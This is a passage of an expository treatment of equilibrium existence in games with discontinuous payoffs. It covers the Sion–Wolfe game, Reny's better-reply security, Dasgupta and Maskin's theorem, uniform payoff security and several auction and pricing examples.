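| **Expected** | 3/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 | −1/7 | 3/7 |

Sion and Wolfe proved that neither player can improve on these guarantees with another mixture, and one can check this with a pair of strategies adapted from *Finite Approximations*.

Whatever mixed strategy player 1 uses, a player 2 who knows it can find a number h slightly below 1/2 such that player 1 picks a number in [h, 1/2) with arbitrarily small probability. This is possible because the interval shrinks to the empty set as h approaches 1/2. Player 2 then chooses h with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. If player 1 picks a number below h, player 1 loses against h and wins against 1, for an expected payoff of −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3. Picking 1/2 or 1 also earns 1/3, and any number between them earns less. Only numbers in [h, 1/2) earn more than 1/3, and player 1 almost never picks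 them. So player 1 cannot guarantee more than 1/3, and the lower value is exactly 1/3.

Now suppose player 1 knows player 2's mixed strategy, and let h be a number slightly below 1/2 such that player 2 almost never picks a number from h up to but not including 1/2. Player 1 can choose 0 with probability 2/7, h with probability 1/7 and 1 with probability 4/7. Player 1's expected payoff is then (−2 + 1 + 4)/7 = 3/7 if player 2 picks a number between 0 and h, (0 − 1 + 4)/7 = 3/7 if player 2 picks 1/2, and (2 + 1 + 0)/7 = 3/7 if player 2 picks 1. Every other number outside that interval gives player 1 more than 3/7. So player 2 cannot hold player 1 below 3/7, and the upper value is exactly 3/7.

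The upper and lower values differ by 9/21 − 7/21 = 2/21, so in every profile one of the players could gain at least 1/21, or about 0.048, by changing strategy. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/21. Dasgupta and Maskin pointed out in 1986 that it has none when ε is small enough.

The bound of 1/21 cannot be improved, because one profile attains it. Suppose player 2 uses the mixture in the second table, and player 1 chooses 0 with probability 1/3, 1/2 with probability 1/6 and 1 with probability 1/2. Player 1's expected payoff is (1/3)(3/7) + (1/6)(1/7) + (1/2)(3/7) = 8/21. Player 1 could raise it to 9/21 by always choosing 0. Player 2 could lower it to 7/21 at best, by always choosing 1. The most either player can gain by deviating is therefore 1/21. If player 1 instead used the equal weights from the first table, player 1 could gain 2/21 and player 2 nothing.

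A possible gain of 1/21 is small when payoffs range from −1 to 1, and far smaller than the gain of 1 that is always available to some player in Wald's game. But unlike in the location game, the players cannot reduce the gain below 1/21 by choosing more carefully.

### The race towards one half

In both halves of the argument, a player who knows the opponent's mixture picks a number closer to 1/2 than nearly all of the opponent's numbers below 1/2. *Finite Approximations* also describes the game as a contest to get closest to 1/2 while staying below it. If the players could choose only from 1/4, 3/8, 7/16, 15/32 and so on, the larger number would always win and the game would be Wald's. The gap in the full game is much smaller because the players can also choose numbers outside this contest.

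The battlefield story shows why neither player wants to choose exactly 1/2. If player 2 sends everything to the first battlefield, only the stationed half unit defends the second. Player 1 wins there by keeping back slightly more than half a unit, but only ties by keeping back exactly half. If player 1 sends everything to the second battlefield, player 2 has to send something to the first and still have more than one unit at the second to win both. Sending slightly less than half to the first is enough, but sending exactly half gives a tie at the second. Each player also wants to outnumber the other at the first battlefield, so each has a reason to send more there, up to but not including half.

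The limits coincide only because the head start is exactly one half. With a head start of a, player 2 must send less than a to the first battlefield to win both against a player 1 who sends nothing there. Player 1 must send less than 1 − a to the first battlefield to hold the second against a player 2 who sends everything to the first. If a is 0.4, player 2 stays below 0.4, so player 1 can send exactly 0.4, which is below player 1's limit of 0.6. If a is 0.6, player 1 stays below 0.4, so player 2 can send 0.55, which is below player 2's limit of 0.6. In neither case do both players have to get as close as possible to the same number without reaching it.

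*Finite Approximations* shows that the game has a value of 1/2 for any head start between 1/3 and 1/2, and a value of 1/3 for any head start between 1/2 and 1. It lacks a value only when the head start is exactly 1/2, which is unlikely in real contests. The switch at 1/2 also makes the game sensitive to details, such as which finite grid of numbers is used to approximate the interval.

Boudreau and Schwartz (2019), in *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game*, found that changing the payoff at a single point also restores an exact equilibrium. At x = 1 and y = 0, player 1 sends everything to the first battlefield, player 2 sends nothing there, and player 1 gets 1. If player 1 got 0 there instead, both players choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each would be an equilibrium.

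This result fits the race explanation even though the point is far from 1/2, because the change lets player 2 stay out of the race. In the original game, player 1 could earn 2/3 against player 2's equal mixture by always choosing 1. After the change, every number earns player 1 exactly 1/3 against that mixture, so player 2 can hold player 1 to the lower value with three fixed numbers and no longer needs one just below 1/2. Boudreau and Schwartz call the original point a "hiding spot" for player 1, and they find similar spots in other two-player games that lack an equilibrium.

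The Sion–Wolfe game is also a test case for theorems that guarantee an equilibrium despite jumps in payoffs. Many of these theorems require some form of payoff security, meaning that each player has a strategy giving nearly their current payoff even if the others shift slightly. The game meets this requirement in pure strategies. If both players choose 0.3, for example, player 1 gets 0 but could switch to 1 and get a payoff of 1 even if player 2 moved a little. Player 2 could switch to 0.55 and win both battlefields even if player 1 moved a little. Carmona (2003), in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, used the game to show that payoff security in pure strategies need not carry over to mixed strategies.

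## When a pure equilibrium is guaranteed despite jumps

When two sellers compete on price, their payoffs jump at every tie. The game still has a pure-strategy equilibrium if their costs are equal, but not if their costs differ. Since the 1980s economists have looked for conditions on the jumps that separate such cases. One is payoff security, which the Sion–Wolfe game satisfies in pure strategies, but it does not guarantee an equilibrium by itself. In 1999 Philip Reny published the central theorem, which guarantees a pure equilibrium when a condition of this kind holds alongside the classical assumptions of compact, convex strategy sets and quasiconcave payoffs.

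### A proof by contradiction

Reny explains that nearly all the theorems in this literature are proved in the same way. Suppose a game has no equilibrium. Then in every profile, at least one player has a strictly better reply than their current strategy. The proof uses these better replies to build a map that assigns a set of replies to each player in every profile, where at least one player's assigned replies are all strictly better than their current strategy. At a fixed point of this map, every player's current strategy is among their assigned replies, so at least one player's strategy would be strictly better than itself. This is impossible, so if the map must have a fixed point, the game has an equilibrium.

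The hard part is to show that the best-reply map has a fixed point. The theorems of Kakutani and Glicksberg guarantee one only if the map has no breaks or jumps as the profile changes, and in games with discontinuous payoffs it can have both. The solution is to use replies that are better but not necessarily best, as long as they stay better throughout a small region around the profile. If the strategy sets are compact, finitely many of these regions cover all the profiles. Where regions overlap, one can average their replies, giving each reply a weight that falls to zero at the edge of its region. Convexity makes the average an available strategy. Quasiconcavity ensures that it earns at least as much as the worst of the replies in it, so it is still a better reply.

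The price game with unequal costs shows how this can fail. Firm 1 has no costs, firm 2 has a cost of 1/2, and both charge 1/2. Firm 1 could gain by charging 0.49. But if firm 1 were charging 0.499, a cut to 0.49 would lower its profit, and firm 2 would have no profitable move either. The same happens with any other price cut, so no better reply works throughout any region around the tie, however small.

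### Four conditions on the jumps

**Upper semicontinuity of the sum of payoffs** means that the players' total payoff never jumps down at a limit. It often holds in economic games because a jump usually moves customers or prizes from one player to another. When two sellers without costs share 100 customers at a price of 5.00, their total revenue is 500, and if one cuts its price to 4.99, the total is 499. With unequal costs, the total can jump down. If firm 1 charges just under 0.60 and firm 2 charges 0.60, together they earn almost 0.60. If both charge 0.60, firm 2 makes the sale half the time at a higher cost, and the total drops to 0.35.

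**Reciprocal upper semicontinuity** is a weaker condition, which Simon proposed in 1987 under the name "complementary discontinuities". Whenever one player's payoff jumps down at a limit, some other player's payoff must jump up, though the gain may be smaller than the loss. Formally, if the profiles xⁿ converge to x, their payoffs converge to a vector α, and uᵢ(x) < αᵢ for some player i, then uⱼ(x) > αⱼ for some player j. The condition holds at the tie at 0.60, where firm 1's payoff drops from 0.60 to 0.30 but firm 2's rises from 0 to 0.05. It fails at a tie at 1/2, where firm 1's payoff drops from 0.50 to 0.25 and firm 2's stays at 0.

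**Payoff security** means that for every profile x and every ε > 0, each player i has a strategy that earns at least uᵢ(x) − ε against all strategies of the others close enough to x₋ᵢ. This strategy may differ from xᵢ. For example, a seller who earns 250 in a tie at 5.00 can charge 4.99 and earn 499, as long as the rival's price moves by less than a cent. The location game in which the sellers can meet only at 0.8 is not payoff secure. When both are there, seller 2 gets half the customers, but if seller 1 moves slightly to the left, seller 2's share drops to about 0.2, and no other position would give seller 2 more.

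**Better-reply security** comes from Reny's *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1999). A game has this property if, for every profile x that is not an equilibrium and every vector α that is a limit of the players' payoffs along profiles approaching x, some player i has a strategy that earns more than αᵢ, by a fixed margin, even if the others deviate slightly from x. In the price game without costs, the limiting payoffs at a tie at 5.00 are 250 each if the sellers tie on the way, or 500 for one and 0 for the other if one of them is always cheaper. In each case, some seller with a limiting payoff of at most 250 can secure 499 by charging 4.99. Reny's definition allows this seller to differ from one limit to another.

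### Reny's theorem

Reny proved that a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies if it meets all of these conditions:

- Every player's strategy set is compact and convex.
- Payoffs are bounded, so that no payoff is larger in size than some fixed number.
- Each player's payoff is quasiconcave in their own strategy.
- The game is better-reply secure.

Every game with continuous payoffs is better-reply secure, because a player with a better reply to x gains almost as much from it at nearby profiles. The theorem therefore includes the classical one. Boundedness is the least important of the theorem's assumptions, since Reny later showed that one can rescale unbounded payoffs to be bounded and then apply it.

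Payoff security and reciprocal upper semicontinuity together imply better-reply security, and are often easier to check in practice. Bich and Laraki (2017) give a short proof in *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions*. Suppose that at some profile x, with limiting payoffs α, no player i can secure more than αᵢ. By payoff security, each player can secure a payoff arbitrarily close to any they could earn against x₋ᵢ, so no strategy earns player i more than αᵢ against x₋ᵢ. In particular, uᵢ(x) ≤ αᵢ for every player, so nobody's payoff jumps up at x. By reciprocal upper semicontinuity, nobody's payoff jumps down either, so the payoffs at x are exactly α. Since no player can earn more than αᵢ by deviating, x is an equilibrium.

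The proof of the theorem has to handle regions where the player who gains by switching varies from profile to profile. At prices of 4.99 and 5.00, for example, only the second seller gains by switching to 4.90, and at 5.00 and 4.99 only the first does. *Games with Discontinuous Payoffs* (McLennan, Monteiro and Tourky, 2009) simplifies this step by restating Reny's condition. Every profile that is not an equilibrium must have a region around it with a target payoff for each player. Each player has one strategy that earns at least their target throughout the region, but in every profile in the region at least one player earns less than their target.

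Where regions overlap, each player averages only the strategies that come with that player's highest target. A fixed point of the resulting map lies in some region, so some player earns less than that region's target. But this player's strategy is an average of strategies that all reach that target or a higher one, so by quasiconcavity it reaches the target too. This contradiction shows that the game has an equilibrium.

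Some important games are better-reply secure without being reciprocally upper semicontinuous. Reny's example is a first-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays their bid. Two bidders have private values drawn independently and uniformly from 1 to 3, and a coin toss settles ties. A strategy specifies a bid, possibly random, for each value. Suppose both bid 1 − 1/n when their value is at most 2, and 1 when it is higher. A bidder with a high value then always outbids one with a low value, and each bidder's expected payoff is 5/8 + 1/(8n).

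As n grows, these rules converge to always bidding 1. At that limit, every auction ends in a tie, the object often goes to the bidder who values it less, and each bidder's expected payoff drops from the limiting payoff of 5/8 to 1/2. A bidder who always bids 9/8 instead can still expect at least 3/4 as long as the rival's rule is close to always bidding 1. This is more than 5/8, as better-reply security requires.

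### Price competition with equal costs

If prices are limited to between 0 and 10 in the earlier example of two sellers with no costs and 100 customers, the strategy sets are compact and convex, and revenue is always between 0 and 1,000. Payoffs are quasiconcave because a seller's revenue rises with their price until that price reaches the rival's, and never rises after that.

The game is payoff secure because each seller can guarantee nearly all of their current revenue even if the rival's price changes slightly. A seller who earns nothing can keep their price, since revenue cannot be negative. A strictly cheaper seller can also keep their price, since a slight change by the rival does not affect their revenue. A seller who ties at a positive price can charge slightly less and remain cheaper after a small enough change by the rival. Total revenue is 100 times the lower price, which varies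 continuously, so the game is also reciprocally upper semicontinuous. By Reny's theorem, it has a pure equilibrium.

In the only equilibrium, both sellers charge their cost, here 0, though the theorem does not identify it. If both prices are positive, a seller who ties or charges more gains by undercutting the other. If only one price is 0, the seller charging it gains by raising it slightly. With a common cost of 2 per unit, the check of payoff security is almost the same, except that a seller making a loss can secure a payoff of 0 by charging 2.

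Reny points out that simpler theorems do not cover this game. Dasgupta and Maskin's 1986 theorem on pure equilibria assumes that no player's payoff jumps down at a limit, but a seller's revenue jumps down when their price rises to match the rival's. Another theorem in Reny's 1999 paper assumes that a player's payoff never jumps up at a limit of the other players' strategies. This game violates that assumption because the revenue of a seller charging 5.00 jumps from 0 to 250 when the rival's price rises to 5.00.

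### Games that miss one condition

The all-pay auction shows that the theorem's quasiconcavity assumption cannot be dropped. Suppose two bidders who value the prize at 1 choose bids from 0 to 1. Their payoffs add up to 1 minus the two bids, so the sum is continuous. The game is payoff secure, because a bidder who ties can bid slightly more, or bid 0 if the tie is at 1. But against a rival bid of 0.30, a bidder's payoff falls from 0 to almost −0.30 as their bid rises toward 0.30, then jumps to almost 0.70 just above it, so it is not quasiconcave. The other assumptions hold, yet the game has no pure equilibrium.

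Carmona constructed two games that show the same for the conditions on jumps. In both, two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 1, and payoffs are quasiconcave. All payoffs are 0, 1 or 2, so a player who can gain by deviating can gain at least 1. If such a game has no exact pure equilibrium, it also has no pure ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

The first game is payoff secure but not reciprocally upper semicontinuous:

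- If x₂ is at most 1/2, player 1 gets 1 when x₁ + x₂ is more than 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If x₂ is above 1/2, player 1 gets 2 by choosing 0 and 1 by choosing anything else.
- If x₁ is at most 1/2, player 2 gets 1 by choosing 0, and 0 otherwise. If x₁ is above 1/2, player 2 gets 2 by choosing a number above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

Player 1 can secure 1 by choosing 1, and player 2 can secure 1 by choosing 0. A payoff of 2 also survives small changes by the other player, because it requires only that the other's number be strictly above 1/2. But best replies cycle. If player 2 chooses a number above 1/2, player 1 wants 0, and player 2 then wants 0 as well. If player 2 chooses 0, player 1 wants a number above 1/2, and player 2 then wants one too.

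Reny's condition fails when both players choose 1/2. If both are slightly above 1/2, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. At exactly 1/2, player 2's payoff drops to 0 while player 1's stays at 1. Player 2 cannot earn more than the limiting payoff of 2. Player 1 could get 2 by choosing 0, but would get nothing if player 2 chose exactly 1/2, so player 1 cannot secure more than 1.

Carmona's second game is reciprocally upper semicontinuous but not payoff secure. Player 1 gets 2 for choosing exactly 1 − x₂. Player 2 gets 2 for choosing exactly x₁, unless x₁ is strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, in which case player 2 gets 1 for choosing exactly x₁ + 1/3. Other choices earn 0, except that when x₂ = 1, player 1 also gets 1 for any positive number up to 2/3. Neither player can secure these payoffs, because even a slight change in the other's choice would lose them.

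If player 2 chooses x₂ = x₁ and player 1 chooses x₁ = 1 − x₂, both must choose 1/2, where matching x₁ is not player 2's best reply. If player 2 chooses x₂ = x₁ + 1/3, player 1's best reply implies x₁ = 1/3, which is just outside the range where x₁ + 1/3 is player 2's best reply. So the game has no equilibrium. The exception for x₂ = 1 keeps the sum of payoffs upper semicontinuous. As x₁ rises to 2/3 and x₂ = x₁ + 1/3 rises to 1, player 2's payoff drops from 1 to 0, and player 1's rises from 0 to 1.

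Under the classical assumptions, payoff security guarantees a pure ε-equilibrium for every positive ε if the most each player can earn, or come arbitrarily close to earning, varies continuously with the others' strategies. Reny and Pavlo Prokopovych found this result independently. Bich and Laraki note that it applies to price competition with unequal costs, where the most firm 1 can earn from a single buyer is firm 2's price, up to the buyer's limit. The continuity condition fails in Carmona's first game, where the most player 1 can earn jumps from 1 to 2 as player 2's strategy passes 1/2. These conditions are not necessary, because the location game has approximate equilibria without being payoff secure.

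### Weaker conditions

Later theorems relax better-reply security by giving players more freedom in how they secure a payoff. Under Reny's 1999 condition, a player must use a single strategy for the whole region around a profile. In a paper published in 2011, McLennan and colleagues allowed finitely many strategies, each for its own part of the region. They used this result to prove that stable configurations exist in games similar to those Thomas Schelling used to study residential segregation.

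Each part of the region must contain its boundary, so that where two parts meet, both strategies work and so do their averages. In Sion's 1958 game, player 1 wins by playing 0 against numbers up to 1/2 and 1 against numbers above 1/2. Without the boundary requirement, these two strategies would satisfy the condition, although the game has no pure equilibrium.

Barelli and Soza (2012), in *A note on the equilibrium existence problem in discontinuous games*, allowed the strategies a player could switch to in order to do better to be infinitely many, provided that they vary continuously with the others' strategies. In a simplified version of one of their examples, firm 1 earns 1 if its product quality exactly matches firm 2's, and firm 2 earns 1 if it chooses the top quality, 1. Otherwise each earns nothing. Both firms choosing 1 is an equilibrium. If firm 2 chooses 1 and firm 1 chooses 0.5,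 firm 1 could do better by matching firm 2. No finite list of qualities contains a match for every quality close to 1, but firm 1 can always copy firm 2, and the copy varies continuously with firm 2's choice.

A separate group of theorems does not require a player to secure a payoff. Instead, for every profile x that is not an equilibrium, there must be one player who can deviate from any profile close enough to x and earn more than they did there. Price competition with equal costs fails the simplest version of this condition, since at prices near 5.00 sometimes only one seller gains by switching to 4.90 and sometimes only the other. Reny's 2020 review unites the two groups in its robust better-reply-correspondence property. In the quasiconcave case, a reply near x has to beat only the smaller of two payoffs, one from the profile the player deviates from and one from a fixed reference profile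 nearby. The replies may again vary, as in Barelli and Soza's condition.

Crettez, Nessah and Tazdaït (2025) further weakened Reny's robust better-reply correspondence property. Their theorem still requires compact, convex strategy sets, but it also covers games whose payoffs are not quasiconcave. It strictly generalises the main results of Reny, McLennan and colleagues, and Barelli and a co-author.

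One natural way to weaken the condition further is to require only that, for each profile that is not an equilibrium, every player can be assigned one fixed strategy so that at every nearby profile at least one player gains by switching to their assigned strategy. Prokopovych proved that this guarantees a pure equilibrium in quasiconcave games where two players choose from [0,1], but there are counterexamples in general.

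At the other extreme, McLennan and colleagues gave a condition that holds if and only if a pure equilibrium exists. It lets the analyst restrict which replies count. To show that every game with an equilibrium meets the condition, they restrict each player to their equilibrium strategy, which requires already knowing the equilibrium. They acknowledge that the result is useful only where one can find suitable restrictions without that knowledge.

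Khan and colleagues object that conditions like Reny's exclude exactly the significant discontinuities, so that the approach "succeeds by assumption where it should succeed by argument". The price game with unequal costs and the location game support this objection, since both are simple economic models that Reny's theorem cannot cover. But equal-cost price competition and first-price auctions also have significant jumps, and they satisfy better-reply security. A game without a pure equilibrium must fail any condition that guarantees one, so weakening the condition further could not bring in the excluded games unless players had a wider choice of strategies or the payoffs at the jumps changed.

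## When a mixed equilibrium is guaranteed despite jumps

Randomising gives a player more strategies to choose from, so Reny's theorem no longer needs to assume that payoffs are quasiconcave. But the conditions on jumps become harder to check, because they have to hold near every probability distribution a player might use.

### Averaging distributions instead of bids

Payoffs in the all-pay auction are not quasiconcave. Against a rival bid of 0.30 for a prize worth 1, bids of 0 and 0.40 earn 0 and 0.60, but a bid of 0.20 loses 0.20. A bidder who tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 0.40 expects 0.30, the average of the two payoffs. In general, mixing two distributions with weights t and 1 − t earns the same weighted average of their payoffs, so the mixed extension, in which players choose distributions and compare expected payoffs, is always quasiconcave.

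The mixed strategies over a compact set form a compact, convex set, even if the original set is not convex. So a game with compact strategy sets and bounded payoffs has a mixed equilibrium whenever its mixed extension is better-reply secure.

The compactness depends on how closeness is defined. Two distributions are close if every continuous function has nearly the same expected value under both. Charging 4.99 for certain is close to charging 5.00 for certain, and drawing a whole-cent price at random from 0 to 1 is close to drawing any price in that range at random. Close distributions can therefore produce ties with very different probabilities, and payoffs jump at ties. A player who wants to secure a payoff against a rival's mixture must allow for small shifts in each of the rival's choices, some up and some down.

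Reny notes that payoff security in pure strategies neither implies payoff security in mixed strategies nor follows from it. The Sion–Wolfe game is payoff secure in pure strategies but not in mixed strategies. For the opposite case, suppose two players pick numbers from 0 to 1. Player 1 earns 1 if the difference between the numbers is irrational and 0 otherwise, and player 2 always earns 0. No single number secures 1 for player 1, because arbitrarily close to any choice by player 2 there are numbers at a rational distance from player 1's. But a uniform draw secures an expected payoff of 1, because its distance from any number player 2 picks is irrational with probability one.

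### Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem

Economists began to take discontinuous games seriously in 1986, when Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published a theorem that covers many economic models. It guarantees a mixed equilibrium if the strategy sets are compact and convex, payoffs are bounded, and the jumps meet these conditions:

- Payoffs jump only where the players' strategies stand in one of finitely many fixed relations, such as equal prices. On a diagram of two sellers' prices, these points form thin diagonal lines.
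- Each player's payoff is weakly lower semicontinuous in their own strategy. Roughly, a player can shift any strategy slightly in some direction and lose almost nothing, whatever the others do.
- The sum of the players' payoffs is upper semicontinuous, so it never jumps down at a limit.

Edgeworth's price competition with limited capacity illustrates the theorem. Suppose 100 customers each want one unit and will pay up to 10, and two sellers with no costs can each supply 60 units. The cheaper seller sells 60 units and the other sells the remaining 40. At a tie each sells 50. This game has no pure equilibrium. If both charge the same positive price, either could charge slightly less and sell 60. If both charge 0, either could charge 10 and earn 400 from the 40 customers the other cannot serve. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller could charge slightly more and still sell 60. Reny's theorem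 for pure strategies does not apply, because payoffs are not quasiconcave. Against a rival price of 8, a seller's revenue rises to almost 480 as their price approaches 8, drops to 320 just above it, and rises again to 400 at a price of 10.

The game meets all of Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions. Revenue jumps only where the prices are equal, a seller who lowers their price slightly loses almost nothing, and the sellers' total revenue varies continuously. In one equilibrium, each seller randomizes over prices from 6.67 to 10, charging at most p with probability 3 − 20/p. A seller who charges p then sells 60 units if the rival charges more and 40 otherwise, and expects to earn p(60 − 20(3 − 20/p)) = 400 at every price in the range. Maskin recounts that the theorem established that this kind of model has an equilibrium for any continuous, downward-sloping demand that reaches zero at a high enough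 price.

The proof uses randomization to smooth out the jumps at ties. Suppose both sellers charge 8 and earn 400 each. If seller 2 cuts their price to 7.99, seller 1's revenue drops to 320. Suppose seller 1 instead draws a price uniformly from 7.90 to 8.00. The chance of matching any given price exactly is zero, so seller 1's expected revenue falls continuously as seller 2's price falls. It is 477 when seller 2 charges 8.00, about 461 at 7.99 and 318 at 7.90. A payoff that varies continuously with the others' pure strategies also varies continuously with their distributions, so seller 1 can secure more than 400 as long as seller 2's distribution stays close enough to charging 8 for certain.

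The same method works for any mixed strategy. The player draws a strategy from the original distribution and shifts it by a small random amount. By weak lower semicontinuity, a suitable shift lowers the expected payoff by less than ε/2. Because the jumps lie on lines and the player no longer picks any single strategy with positive probability, a small enough change in the others' distributions lowers it by at most another ε/2. The player has secured their payoff to within ε, so the mixed extension is payoff secure.

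If the sum of payoffs never jumps down as pure strategies vary, the expected sum never jumps down as distributions vary. One player's expected payoff can then jump down only if another's jumps up, which is reciprocal upper semicontinuity. Together with payoff security, this guarantees a mixed equilibrium by Reny's theorem.

Before Reny's theorem, Dasgupta and Maskin restricted each player to a finite grid of strategies, where Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium, and made the grid finer and finer. Under their conditions, any limit of the grid equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game. The location game violates one of these conditions, weak lower semicontinuity, because seller 2 gets half the customers in the tie at 0.8 and about a fifth after any move to the right. Its grid equilibria converge to that tie, which is not an equilibrium because seller 1 would rather move.

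When firms with different costs produce only what they sell, a tie can lower their total profit, which violates the condition on the sum. Maskin showed that a mixed equilibrium still exists if demand is continuous and each firm's cost per extra unit rises with output. The proof raises the payoffs at ties just enough to make their sum upper semicontinuous, then applies the theorem to the altered game. In an equilibrium of that game, no firm can tie with positive probability at a price where the alteration matters, because it would earn more by charging slightly less. The alteration therefore does not affect what the firms earn in equilibrium, and Maskin shows that the same strategies are an equilibrium of the original game.

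### Finitely many better replies

Reny later proved a more general theorem with a much shorter proof. A game has the finite better-reply property if, for every mixed profile m that is not an equilibrium, there is a finite list of mixed strategies for each player such that, in every profile m′ close enough to m, some player i has a strategy m̂ᵢ on their list with

uᵢ(m̂ᵢ, m′₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(m′).

The player who gains and the strategy may both differ from one m′ to another. A game with this property has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if its strategy sets are compact and its payoffs are bounded and have well-defined expected values.

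To prove this, suppose the game has no equilibrium. Then around every mixed profile there is a region in which some player can always gain by switching to a strategy on a finite list. The set of mixed profiles is compact, so finitely many of these regions cover it. Combining their lists gives each player i a single finite list Fᵢ. At every mixed profile, some player i would then gain by switching to a strategy in Fᵢ.

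Now suppose each player must choose from their list Fᵢ. This finite game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, in which players may mix the strategies on their lists. A mixture of mixed strategies is a mixed strategy of the original game, so this equilibrium is also a profile m* of the original game. Because m* is an equilibrium of the finite game, no player can gain by switching to a strategy on their list. But we showed that in every profile some player can gain from such a switch, so the assumption that the original game has no equilibrium was false.

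The proof does not use quasiconcavity, but it does need a mixture of listed strategies to be a strategy in the original game and to earn the average of their payoffs. Pure strategies lack this property, since tossing a coin between prices of 4 and 6 is not the same as charging 5. This is why a similar condition on pure strategies, with one fixed better reply per player, does not guarantee a pure equilibrium in general.

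Wald's game shows why the strategy sets must be compact. Near any profile, some player gains by naming a large enough number, so the game has the finite better-reply property, but no finite list of numbers works for all profiles at once. If the players can name only numbers up to 100, both naming 100 is an equilibrium of the finite game, although either would gain by naming 101. The location game has compact strategy sets but lacks the property. Against a rival at 0.8, each strategy on a finite list earns seller 1 some fixed share below 0.8, and seller 1 can earn more by standing close enough to 0.8. In such a profile, neither seller gains by switching to a strategy on the lists.

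The finite better-reply property holds whenever the mixed extension is better-reply secure. It also holds under the condition in a 1993 theorem by Baye, Tian and Zhou, which requires that, near any profile that is not an equilibrium, one fixed set of unilateral deviations raise the sum of the deviators' payoffs. If the sum rises, at least one player gains by deviating.

All of these conditions imply that profiles close to a non-equilibrium are not equilibria either, but this fails in some games that have an equilibrium. Suppose commander A divides a budget of 1 between two battlefields, each worth 1/2, and commander B has a budget of 0.4. The higher bid wins each battlefield, and a tie splits it. If A bids 0.4 and 0.6 and B bids 0.4 on the first battlefield, B gets 1/4. This is not an equilibrium, because A could win everything by bidding 0.5 on each. But if A bids 0.401 and 0.599, both bids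 exceed B's whole budget, so A wins everything and neither side can gain by changing. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) gives an example along these lines, in which the mixed extension is neither payoff secure nor better-reply secure although the game has a pure equilibrium.

### A condition on pure strategies

Checking these conditions directly means working with regions of distributions. *Uniform payoff security and Nash equilibrium in compact games* (Monteiro and Page, 2007) gives a condition that involves only pure strategies. A game is uniformly payoff secure if, for every player i, every pure strategy xᵢ and every ε > 0, there is a single pure strategy x̂ᵢ such that, for every choice y₋ᵢ by the others, x̂ᵢ earns more than uᵢ(xᵢ, y₋ᵢ) − ε against all choices close enough to y₋ᵢ.

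Ordinary payoff security lets a player's replacement strategy depend on what the others are playing, while uniform payoff security requires one replacement that works against everything they might play. Monteiro and Page proved that the mixed extension is payoff secure under this stronger condition. If the sum of payoffs is also upper semicontinuous, the game has a mixed equilibrium.

To see why, let m be any mixed profile. Player i's expected payoff is an average over the pure strategies in their mixture, so at least one of these, xᵢ, earns at least uᵢ(m) against the others' mixtures. Let g(y₋ᵢ) be the payoff that the replacement x̂ᵢ is sure to earn, or nearly earn, when the others choose something very close to y₋ᵢ. By uniform payoff security, g(y₋ᵢ) is at least uᵢ(xᵢ, y₋ᵢ) − ε everywhere, so its expected value under m₋ᵢ is at least uᵢ(m) − ε. Because g can jump down at a limit but never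 up, its expected value cannot fall by much when the distribution changes slightly. So x̂ᵢ earns at least uᵢ(m) − 2ε against all distributions close enough to m₋ᵢ.

In the capacity game, the replacement for a positive price is a slightly lower one, and the replacement for 0 is 0. In the all-pay auction with bids from 0 to 1, the replacement for a bid below 1 is a slightly higher bid. A bid of 1 never earns more than 0, so its replacement is a bid of 0. The sum of payoffs is also continuous, so the auction has a mixed equilibrium by Monteiro and Page's theorem. Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions narrowly fail to cover it, because a bidder who ties at 1 loses 1/2 on average but almost 1 after lowering the bid slightly. Uniform payoff security lets the bidder switch to 0 instead.

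A procurement rule that Morocco introduced in 2023 shows the limits of the condition. *The Moroccan Public Procurement Game* (Riane, 2025) studies this rule, which awards a contract to the highest bid below a reference price. The reference price is the average of the authority's cost estimate and the mean bid. If no bid is below it, the lowest bid wins. Suppose the estimate is 9, two firms may bid any amount from 0 to 12, and each cares only about winning. When both bid below 9, the higher bid wins unless it is less than a third as far from 9 as the lower bid. For example, 6 beats 3, but 8 loses to 3 because the reference price is then 7.25. A firm that knows its rival's bid can always win, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

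The game is not uniformly payoff secure. A bid of 6 beats all lower bids and ties with 6, but a slightly higher bid would lose to bids near 0, and a slightly lower one would lose to bids just under 6. Staying at 6 also fails, because the tie becomes a loss if the rival bids slightly more.

Riane nevertheless finds two mixed equilibria for two firms. In one, each firm tosses a coin to decide whether to draw its bid uniformly from 0 to 6 or from 6 to 8. A bid of 3 wins with probability 1/2, since it beats the quarter of bids below 3 and the quarter above 7. A bid of 7 also wins half the time, because it beats the bids between 3 and 7. Every other bid from 0 to 8 has the same chance of winning. In the other equilibrium, each firm draws its bid from 0 to 8 with a probability density inversely proportional to the bid's distance from 9. For more than two firms, Riane uses an extended version of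 Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem to prove that a symmetric equilibrium exists.

### First-price auctions with private values

In a first-price auction with private values, the sum of payoffs can jump down at a tie, so neither Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem nor Monteiro and Page's applies directly. In Reny's example with values from 1 to 3, bidders with values above 2 bid 1 and the others bid slightly less. As the lower bid rises toward 1, each bidder's expected payoff approaches 5/8, but when the lower bid equals 1, the payoff drops to 1/2.

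The two bidders together lose 1/4 at the limit. With probability 1/2, exactly one bidder has a value above 2, and the two values then differ by 1 on average. Before the limit, the bidder with the higher value wins in these cases. At the limit, a coin toss gives the object to the lower-value bidder half the time, for an expected loss of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4.

Always bidding 9/8 nevertheless secures the better reply that Reny's theorem needs. If the rival's rule is close enough to always bidding 1, the rival bids less than 9/8 with probability at least 6/7. The bidder's value is 2 on average, so the expected payoff is at least 6/7 × (2 − 9/8) = 3/4. The tie wastes part of the object's value, but a bidder who bids slightly more avoids the tie and also wins the auctions that would otherwise go to the rival.

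Reny's 1999 paper showed that a large class of first-price auctions is better-reply secure, which guarantees equilibria that may involve random bids. A strategy in these games assigns a distribution of bids to each value. Two strategies are close if they lead to nearly the same joint distribution of values and bids.

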